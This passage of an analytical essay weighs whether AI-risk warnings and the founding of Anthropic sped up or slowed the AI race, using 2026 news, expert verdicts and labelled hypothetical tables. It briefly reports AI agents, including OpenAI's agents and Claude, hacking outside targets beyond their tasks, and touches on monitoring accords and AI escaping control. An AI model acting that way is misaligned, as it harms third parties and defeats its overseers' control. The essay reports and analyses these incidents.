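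OpenAI's founders left better evidence, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of their emails public. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message Sam Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would receive start-up-like pay. That year, he also wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

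Altman's email closely matches the third step of the mechanism. Musk's emails express a similar fear of rivals. In 2016, two years after Google bought DeepMind, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

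Musk gave a simpler explanation in court in April 2026. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. The emails are better evidence, because Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose and so had a reason to emphasise safety in his testimony. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI was founded.

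Fear wasn't the only motive. In another email listed by Tech Emails, Altman proposed that OpenAI should try to build general AI before anyone else did, and that the technology should serve "individual empowerment". But he later gave the warnings some of the credit, writing on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously. Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who was complaining about the race.

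Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the critics in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. If so, the founders heard the warning along with explicit advice against starting OpenAI. That may clear Yudkowsky and Soares of blame, but it strengthens the worry that warnings can backfire, because even careful speakers can't choose which part of a warning their listeners will act on.

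### Would the same people have come anyway?

Defenders of the warnings reply that AI's growing abilities, and the money to be made from them, would have drawn the same people into the field. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would become the best way to speed up medical research, and that he came to understand the risks afterwards. Google didn't need warnings either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that the company had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015.

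This reply is weaker for 2010, when few investors would fund work on AGI and a founder who missed one might have waited years for another. Torres goes much further and thinks it plausible that there would be no AGI race without the people who warned about it. The evidence doesn't support that. It suggests that they may have made the race start earlier, but a company as rich as Google had good commercial reasons to develop AI anyway.

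Defenders of the warnings can reply that Altman and Musk would have founded OpenAI without them, or that some other company would have done the same work. These two replies are easy to confuse. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the founders needed the warnings. Suppose also that OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by 18 months compared with a world in which nobody replaced it, but that other companies would have made up 12 of those months. The warnings then brought advanced AI forward by an average of 0.5 × (18 − 12), or 3 months. These inputs are invented, but a defender who argues for a smaller number has to say which input is wrong.

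Altman also gave the second reply, that AI was going to happen anyway, as his reason for founding OpenAI. People who don't think it excuses starting an AI company should be reluctant to accept it as an excuse for warnings that led to one.

### Free publicity

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AI would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on AI. His example is a dispute in which Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded aggressively and turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that this was "perhaps in part because of the hype", which is only a guess about Hegseth's motives, though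 a reasonable one.

The charge about money depends on how good the technology is. Marcus thought that AI companies were making promises they couldn't keep. If their products were poor, frightening predictions would be a good explanation for why investors paid so much for them. But by September 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. The newsletter writer Alberto took this as the clearest sign that two American companies were dominating progress. Better products would attract more investment on their own, so warnings would explain less of it.

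Warnings can also frighten investors away. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* links to its live coverage of a day in September when the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell by more than 1 percent. In the headline, NDTV Profit blamed both calls for an AI slowdown and oil at $110 a barrel, so we can't tell how much the calls contributed.

### What happened in September 2026

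In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

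Rival company heads quickly backed him. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario" and said OpenAI would also welcome outside evaluators (Khaleej Times, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026). Agreeing in public takes little effort, but none of these men answered the warning by promising to go faster.

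President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and during a phone call to a conference he called it "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump already supported fast AI development before the essay and was never going to order a slowdown, so his refusal didn't speed up the race. Evidence of acceleration would be new money for a race, or his refusal of a safety rule that he would have accepted without the essay.

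But on 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Brockman, signed a voluntary accord. Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside evaluator and have an independent committee of the board oversee it all. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord followed reports of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems, and doesn't mention the essay. The incidents alone may have persuaded Trump, so it is hard to say how much credit Amodei deserves.

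An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI. The Straits Times published Reuters' report of the editorial as *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Alberto attributes the phrase to President Xi Jinping, which would make it a far more serious response. An evaluator looking for signs of a race between states should check who used the phrase, because harsh words from a newspaper are less likely to signal a change in policy than the same words from a head of state.

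China's hostility also had a cause besides the warning. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that Amodei used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. The foreign ministry's rebuke was partly an answer to his call for chip restrictions, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Few governments would welcome such an essay, even if they agreed with it about the risks. An evaluator would have to find a warning without demands about chips to learn how China responds to warnings themselves.

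Some of the Chinese criticism was compatible with cooperation. China Daily, another state newspaper, accused the American companies of trying to slow China's progress, but it said that the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* adds that Chinese regulators accept that AI might escape human control. Any damage the essay did to relations didn't stop the White House from taking steps later that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

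The fourth channel, polarisation, may have played a role in Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour his own company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) is much more worried about AI companies than Sacks is, but he also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A warning from someone with no company to protect would be harder to dismiss this way, but it might win fewer concessions from rivals.

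### What surveys can and cannot reveal

A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the response with the responses to earlier resignations. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and another Anthropic researcher's in February 2026 drew about 1 million. If nearly the same message can draw a hundred times as many views at a different moment, the effect of one warning is a poor guide to the effect of the next.

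Lichtenberg suggests two explanations. The first is that people had already turned against AI data centres. The second is that beliefs can spread because people keep hearing them, whether or not they are true. Polls support the first explanation. In one survey, 64 percent of people said building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. But opinion had turned in February and March, months before Coxon resigned, so the polls don't measure the effect of his warning.

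The early political reaction was less partisan than critics might have expected. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Trump later attacked the critics of AI, and his supporters may have followed him. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly could show whether they did.

A survey experiment could isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning people to read that AI may cause a catastrophe, that it may cause a catastrophe and will also give great power to whoever has it first, or something unrelated. Researchers would then ask separately about regulation and about racing China, because a warning may raise support for both. If support for regulation rose from 50 to 55 percent and support for racing from 40 to 46, someone who asked only about regulation would call the message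 a success. The polls about data centres contain no such comparison.

Even a good experiment would provide little evidence about how founders respond to warnings. If a message persuades 10,000 ordinary people to support regulation and one billionaire to start an AI company, the average response will look very good, but the message may still have done more harm than good. Emails and interviews are better evidence of how such rare individuals respond.

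### The other side of the account

OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators is the clearest benefit of Amodei's essay. Altman made the promise in the post where he agreed with Amodei, and he said he was following Amodei's lead, which is more direct evidence than most claims about advocacy have. Anthropic has since begun working with its own evaluators.

A promise still has to make AI safer, and Karpf doubts that this one will, because bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns much less than the people around her may soon apply for a job there. The White House accord has similar weaknesses. It isn't legally binding, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing models.

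Advocacy may have had more effect through legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated rules requiring companies to assess the risks of the models they sell. But companies and campaigners can support a law that would have passed anyway, so an evaluator would need to know which votes they changed or which clauses they wrote before giving them credit for it.

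Warnings that led people to found AI companies may also have had a benefit. Altman and Musk feared AI before they had an AI company to defend, which may have made them more willing to support a slowdown in 2026. Otherwise, the companies might have been run by people who assured everyone that there was nothing to worry about. But some prominent people would probably have taken the danger seriously once they saw what AI could do, whoever ran the companies. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, for example, began warning the public in 2023, when he left Google so that he could speak freely.

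### The three tests

Warnings differ too much to test as a group, so suppose the head of an AI company plans an essay like Amodei's. The baseline is a world with the same accidents and resignations but no essay.

*Low backfire risk.* An essay costs almost nothing, but the harm it may do depends on who reads it. Suppose a warning has a 2 percent chance of inspiring a new frontier company that does 200 units of harm, and can do no other harm. The expected loss is 4 units, and the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes is 0.02 × 200 ÷ 0.05, or 80 units. Figures like these were more plausible in 2010 than they are now, because every large investor and government has since heard that AI is powerful. A new warning can do little to make AI more attractive to them, but may still make them considerably more afraid of it. The claim is therefore easier to defend for a warning today than for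 one in 2010, but anyone making it must still estimate the harm from rivalry between states.

*Positive sign across scenarios.* It is useful to divide the scenarios by what leaders already fear, because one essay is unlikely to change those fears much. The next table uses invented averages for two versions of the essay, one with an added demand for limits on chip sales to a rival country.

| Version of the essay | Leaders mainly fear AI | Leaders mainly fear each other |
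|---|---|---|
| With the demand about chips | 10 − 1 = +9 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Without it | 8 − 1 = +7 | 2 − 1 = +1 |

The first number in each cell is the benefit, and the second is the harm from faster racing. The version with the demand fails if leaders mainly fear each other. Without the demand, the essay does some good in both scenarios. But if leaders mainly fear AI, it does less good than the version with the demand, because some officials will support a slowdown only if their own country keeps its lead. If Amodei is right that the chip restrictions are valuable in themselves, their value belongs in the table too and could reverse the result.

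*High expected value.* If there is an even chance that leaders mainly fear each other, the version with the demand is worth +2.5 and the version without it is worth +4. The version with the demand is worse than doing nothing if that chance is above 9 ÷ 13, or about 69 percent. The real essay's known benefits are OpenAI's promise and perhaps some part of the accord, and nobody has yet shown that the essay led a company or government to speed up. So its expected value is probably positive. Showing that it is high would take more evidence, because that depends on whether companies actually slow down.

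### A good slowdown and a good call for one

People often argue that they should call for a slowdown because it would make AI safer. This follows only if the call makes a slowdown more likely without doing more harm in some other way. DiGiovanni would describe this as a gap between outcome robustness and implementation robustness.

Suppose a slowdown would be worth 100 units and has a 10 percent chance of happening without a call for one. If the call raises the chance to 11 percent, its average benefit is 1 unit. If it also does 3 units of harm by alarming rival states, the net effect is a loss of 2 units. The call must raise the chance by more than three percentage points to do good on average. Describing how dangerous AI is helps justify the value of 100 units, but the dispute is about whether the call raises the chance by one percentage point or five.

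Marcus may be right that years of warnings helped the companies they were meant to restrain, but that wouldn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea. Trump's refusal also doesn't show that Amodei was wrong to ask, since the same request could succeed with someone else.

The call may also produce a different slowdown from the one its supporters intended. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other rivals didn't slow down. If American companies slowed while equally capable but less careful ones carried on, the result could be worse than no slowdown. So even the figure of 100 units may be wrong if it ignores who would slow down.

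## Founding an AI company in order to make AI safer

Some people who feared what AI might do responded by building it themselves, which is partly how OpenAI began. In 2021 a group of its researchers, led by Dario Amodei, left after a dispute with the company's leaders and founded Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. Anthropic now trains some of the most capable models in the world, and in November 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. People who think AI is dangerous disagree about whether founding Anthropic reduced the danger.

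### The race to the top

Amodei set out Anthropic's theory of change in November 2026. He wrote that building AI carefully could let the company reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He states a baseline, which many defences of AI safety work leave out.

He calls the strategy a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to match its responsible practices because such practices attract good staff. His main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates accept a job because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will name a practice it is proud of, which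 would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

The strategy also requires Anthropic to build powerful models. In its 2023 *Core views*, the company argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. Amodei adds that the leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

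In a footnote, he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Founding Anthropic and keeping it in the lead are therefore separate interventions, and showing that founding it was a good idea doesn't show that it should lead. Suppose that as a close follower, Anthropic would do 6 units of good by example and 2 units of harm by speeding up the field, while as the leader it would do 9 units of good and 7 of harm. Founding it would then do net good in both cases, 4 units as a follower and 2 as the leader, but moving from follower to leader would make things worse by 2 units.

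### What Anthropic can point to

Amodei's most concrete example is Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards. Until then, only selected partners working on cyberdefence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that waiting lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the defenders' head start seems to have been useful.

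The credit the founding deserves depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If the same researchers would have built such a model at a less careful company that would have released it in February, Anthropic gave defenders four extra months. If nobody else would have had such a model until June or later, Anthropic's delay only undid an acceleration it had caused.

The company has also slowed its training. It postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and safety, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 days and 60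 is a fair measure of how much longer Anthropic thinks it could wait if its competitors had to wait too.

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough to block a lot of legitimate work, and Amodei says biologists joke about them. This is good evidence that Anthropic will make its products less useful for the sake of safety. But he also says competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser restrictions, which suggests that rivals don't always copy good practice and may profit from refusing to.

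The record on laws is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in passing California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. But in the autumn of 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state laws only with "a very strong federal standard" and promised to revise the text. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that the draft fell far short of that standard. Amodei came out against broad federal override in November, after the criticism.

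### What critics blame it for

The usual objection to founding another AI company is that one more strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives figures that support part of this. Excluding Google's Gemini, the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. Revenue pays for computing power, which companies use to build better models. But some of Anthropic's customers would have bought from OpenAI or Google instead, and we can't tell how many from these figures.

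Another criticism is that Anthropic hires too many of the people who worry about AI. In a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that this is a real concern. If most of them work in one place, they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise their employer and all depend on the same company behaving well. He took the job anyway because he thought he could do more to shape the character of Anthropic's models there than elsewhere.

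Critics also say that Anthropic's promises have weakened. It has dropped its commitment to make its own models acceptably safe whatever its rivals do. It also now pushes the frontier, and Carlsmith notes some evidence that early investors thought it had committed not to. If Anthropic made and broke that promise, he would trust its other promises less. But he thinks it took costly steps to hold back at first, and he distinguishes breaking a promise from being sincerely reluctant and later giving way.

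Some of the largest benefits people hope for from Anthropic depend on what it will do in a crisis, so weak commitments matter a great deal to the expected value of founding it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Anthropic will face a choice between stopping a dangerous project and keeping its lead, and that stopping would be worth 50 units. This possibility adds 8 units (0.2 × 50 × 0.8) to the value of founding the company if it is 80 percent likely to stop, but only 2 if it is 20 percent likely to. Carlsmith says he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

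*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a different objection from the commentator Liron Shapira. Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but says that if even they are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This harm would be hard to measure because other companies already had plenty of reasons to build AI. It may be larger among young researchers choosing a career than among executives.

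### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, brought several of these complaints together in a list of nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its stated purpose. He was dissatisfied with the company's answer to the outcry over the draft bill. Amodei replied at length on 21 October. Zvi sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

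| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up AI research and lets Claude lead 26 percent of its AI development tasks | These are ordinary business and began before his call for a slowdown |
| It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy and added a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on the internal use of models | The company needs the flexibility |
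| It told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, commented that "you can't do safety from second place" and circulated the draft bill | He takes responsibility and accepts that Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei then gave nine examples of his own, including the delay to Mythos, the biological safeguards, the dispute with the defence department and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He said Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

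These examples are good evidence of Anthropic's motives, since a company that cared only about profit would probably have made fewer such decisions. But they show what Anthropic gave up, and a claim about the value of founding the company requires evidence of what the world gained. A decision's benefit to the world needn't match its cost to the company, and one that costs a billion dollars may achieve nothing. Zvi adds that circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions, in ways that weren't obvious to the public. If so, the decisions are also weaker evidence of its motives.

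The remark about second place also conflicts with Amodei's own footnote. If Anthropic can do useful safety work without leading, its supporters have to defend the extra acceleration that comes from leading.

### Twice as fast as before

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This looks like strong evidence for the critics.

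METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

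The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow earlier, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

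But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and to judge the founding of the company we need to compare today's world with one that has no Anthropic. In that world, most of its researchers would have worked somewhere else, and AI would have sped up their work there too. If the world would have reached today's frontier three months later without Anthropic, then founding the company brought the frontier forward by three months, whether Anthropic's own progress doubled, tripled or stayed the same.

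Even the gap between Anthropic and its nearest rival wouldn't be a reliable measure of the company's effect. The gap overstates the effect if the rival would have been further ahead with Anthropic's staff, and understates it if the rival hurried because Anthropic was competing with it.

METR's estimate is more useful for judging the recent delay. At double speed, even stopping completely for six weeks would lose only about twelve weeks of progress at the old pace, and Anthropic gained about fifty-two extra weeks of such progress in the past year. The delay applies to training one model, so it probably loses less than twelve weeks.

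### Verdicts from people who had to choose

Carlsmith has written one of the most careful defences of Anthropic. He thinks the company is "net positive in expectation for the world", because frontier companies are well placed to do certain valuable things and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples include studying alignment in the newest models, showing the public when models behave dangerously and supporting good regulation. He judges that these benefits outweigh the company's contribution to racing and faster AI progress. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

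He also says he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He warns that the comparison can mislead people who forget to consider what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that the kind of AI these companies are building will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will cause or contribute to such a disaster. He doesn't believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

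One reader commented that the post reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, although Carlsmith concludes the opposite. But Carlsmith claims only a positive expected value, which is consistent with a serious chance of terrible harm.

Carlsmith had accepted a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, which gave him a reason to think well of the company. He says the company's overall value isn't decisive for his choice to work there, because one person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also doesn't think the company's record settles whether it should shut down. He thinks Anthropic shouldn't shut down alone now, partly because some rivals would carry on, but that a time may come when it should drop out of the race.

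Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, has been even more tentative. A critic wrote in a forum discussion that it was an open question whether the safety work Tallinn had paid for made up for what the companies had developed. Tallinn agreed and added that "sign uncertainty sucks". He said it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

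His defence is largely that he was replaceable, since he thinks the founders would have raised as much money without him, perhaps on better terms. He also gives more to AI safety when his investments do well, which tends to happen when AI is progressing quickly and the money is most needed. This is a reasonable case for investing, but it can't show that founding the company was a good idea. Being replaceable also reduces his credit for any good Anthropic does as much as it reduces his blame for any harm.

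Tallinn accepted that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or contribute to what he saw as an increase in risk. He also worried that owning part of the company would bias him.

Other critics are certain that founding Anthropic did more harm than good. One argues that starting a "safety-first" company and then competing on capabilities lost so much time that nothing else Anthropic does could make up for it. Part of this critic's case is the work that Amodei and his colleagues did on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Carlsmith agrees that Amodei's early work sped up capabilities, but that work took place at OpenAI, so it belongs in the baseline for judging the decision to found Anthropic.

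Defenders answer that investors would have paid someone else to do the same research, and that the remaining companies would have lobbied harder against regulation. One defender roughly estimated that $0.1 billion is spent on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. If a new company raised these to $1 billion and $210 billion, safety spending would grow tenfold and capabilities spending by 5 percent, so the defender thought the company was very unlikely to cause an extinction that would otherwise have been avoided. But ten times the money may produce far less than ten times the progress, especially if much alignment work has to happen in sequence, as Soares thinks.

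Zvi thinks Anthropic can be both "the best given the alternatives" and not good enough. He thinks it looks excellent to anyone who believes the problems are hard but solvable with the company's methods. If they are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever company leads, and that a race to a "top" that is still inadequate doesn't justify the race to superintelligence that comes with it.

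### Eight ways the world might be

These verdicts differ mainly because people give different answers to three questions:

- Will rivals copy good safety practice when a successful competitor shows that it works?
- Would the frontier have moved as fast without Anthropic?
- Is alignment solvable in the time there would have been without Anthropic?

The last question leaves out Anthropic's own effect on the time available, which counts as part of the harm.

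The evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices is mixed. Amodei's story about hiring supports it, as does OpenAI's promise in September to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published frameworks similar to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy after it came out in 2023. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit. Some rivals also advertise weaker biological safeguards, which is evidence against copying.

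Nobody has good evidence on the second question, and views on the third vary widely. Amodei thinks that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". Carlsmith thinks the best available plan depends on either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us.

The next table uses invented figures for one supporter and one critic. The first number in each calculation is the good that Anthropic does, and the second is the harm. Both expect the company to do more good if rivals copy it, and more harm if it speeds up frontier AI development. The critic also subtracts 2 units in every scenario for drawing in talent and making AI development respectable.

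| Rivals copy? | Frontier as fast anyway? | Alignment solvable in time? | Supporter's view | Critic's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 − 0 = +8 | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 − 0 = +3 | 1 − 2 = −1 (negative) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 8 − 3 = +5 | 5 − 8 = −3 (negative) |
| Yes | No | No | 3 − 5 = −2 (negative) | 1 − 12 = −11 (negative) |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 − 0 = +2 | 1 − 2 = −1 (negative) |
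| No | Yes | No | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 2 = −2 (negative) |
| No | No | Yes | 2 − 3 = −1 (negative) | 1 − 8 = −7 (negative) |
| No | No | No | 1 − 5 = −4 (negative) | 0 − 12 = −12 (negative) |

The supporter and the critic agree on whether the founding did good or harm in four of the eight scenarios. Both think it did good if all three answers are yes, and both think it did harm if Anthropic sped up the frontier and at least one of the other answers is no. They disagree in the other four, and the evidence that would help depends on the scenario. For example, if the frontier would have moved just as fast anyway, they need to know how much harm Anthropic does by attracting talent and lending respectability, and more data about the pace of progress won't help.

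### What the bet can and can't support

*High expected value.* If each answer has a 70 percent chance of being yes, independently of the others, the supporter values the founding at about +4.0 and the critic at about −1.3. At 30 percent each, the supporter's figure falls to −0.8. At 90 percent each, the critic's rises to +1.6. Either of them could therefore change sides by revising only these probabilities and keeping the numbers in the table.

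The supporter's case doesn't depend on any one of the three answers. If the other two stay at 70 percent, the expected value is still +0.6 when rivals certainly won't copy good practice, +1.5 when Anthropic certainly sped up the frontier, and +0.9 when alignment certainly isn't solvable in time. The case fails when several answers become doubtful together, which could happen if they share a cause. An industry too hurried to copy good practice, for example, may also be too hurried to solve alignment.

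Founding the company counts as having high expected value only if it was also better than what the founders could have done instead. They could have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution, set up an institute to test other companies' models, or campaigned for laws. The YouTuber Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thinks Anthropic is well placed to work on safety but that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. A founder who shares that view has to explain why starting a company was better than trying to persuade everyone to stop.

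The claim that founding Anthropic was positive in every scenario fails even on the supporter's figures, because three of the eight averages are negative. In all three, Anthropic sped up frontier AI development. Amodei says that being ahead accelerates the field, so his supporters can't easily exclude those scenarios.

*Low backfire risk.* By the supporter's figures, the scenarios in which the founding does harm on average have a combined probability of about 15 percent. If the founding raised the chance of human extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point in those scenarios, the expected loss would be 0.15 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 1.2 million lives, before counting future generations. The founding may save many more lives than that on average, but the downside isn't small. The people who bear this risk also had no say in the decision, and Carlsmith thinks no private company should be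 in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

### How a good bet comes to sound safe

People can turn a claim about expected value into a claim about safety without noticing. Imagine a donor who decides in 2021 that Anthropic is a good bet, even though it has a fair chance of doing harm. A few years later the company is thriving and has published a lot of safety research, and she tells a friend that supporting it was the safe choice. The friend takes a job there on capabilities without asking whether his own work will do harm. But the donor only had grounds for saying that the gains from supporting the company outweighed the losses on average, and she had no grounds for saying the same of every job there.

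Anthropic is a safety-minded company and may well be more careful than its rivals, but that doesn't mean founding it carried little risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. This doesn't show that founding the company carried little risk either, because it doesn't cover later models or any harm the company does by making its competitors hurry.

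Some of Amodei's wording could encourage people to think of founding Anthropic as safe, though he doesn't call it that. He first says the theory of change "could" reduce the overall risk, and later writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". The record can show that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue and that rivals sometimes follow, but not yet much about the worst outcomes, because they would come from systems more powerful than any that exist today.

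Suppose an observer in 2021 thought there was a 15 percent chance that founding Anthropic would eventually do great harm. Suppose also that the record so far had a 90 percent chance of looking this good if the founding was going to do great harm, since the harm would come later, and a 95 percent chance if it wasn't. After seeing the record, the observer should lower that estimate only to about 14 percent.

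Carlsmith avoids the mistake by stating the danger alongside the verdict. A supporter who wanted to do the same might put the claim like this:

Founding Anthropic probably lowered the risk from AI on average, compared with its founders staying at OpenAI or working elsewhere. But it had a substantial chance of raising the risk, and the harm could then be as bad as human extinction. The conclusion would change if rivals stopped copying Anthropic's safety practices and the company turned out to have sped up frontier AI development by a year or more.

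A recruiter would find this harder to use than "we make AI safe", but a candidate could check it.
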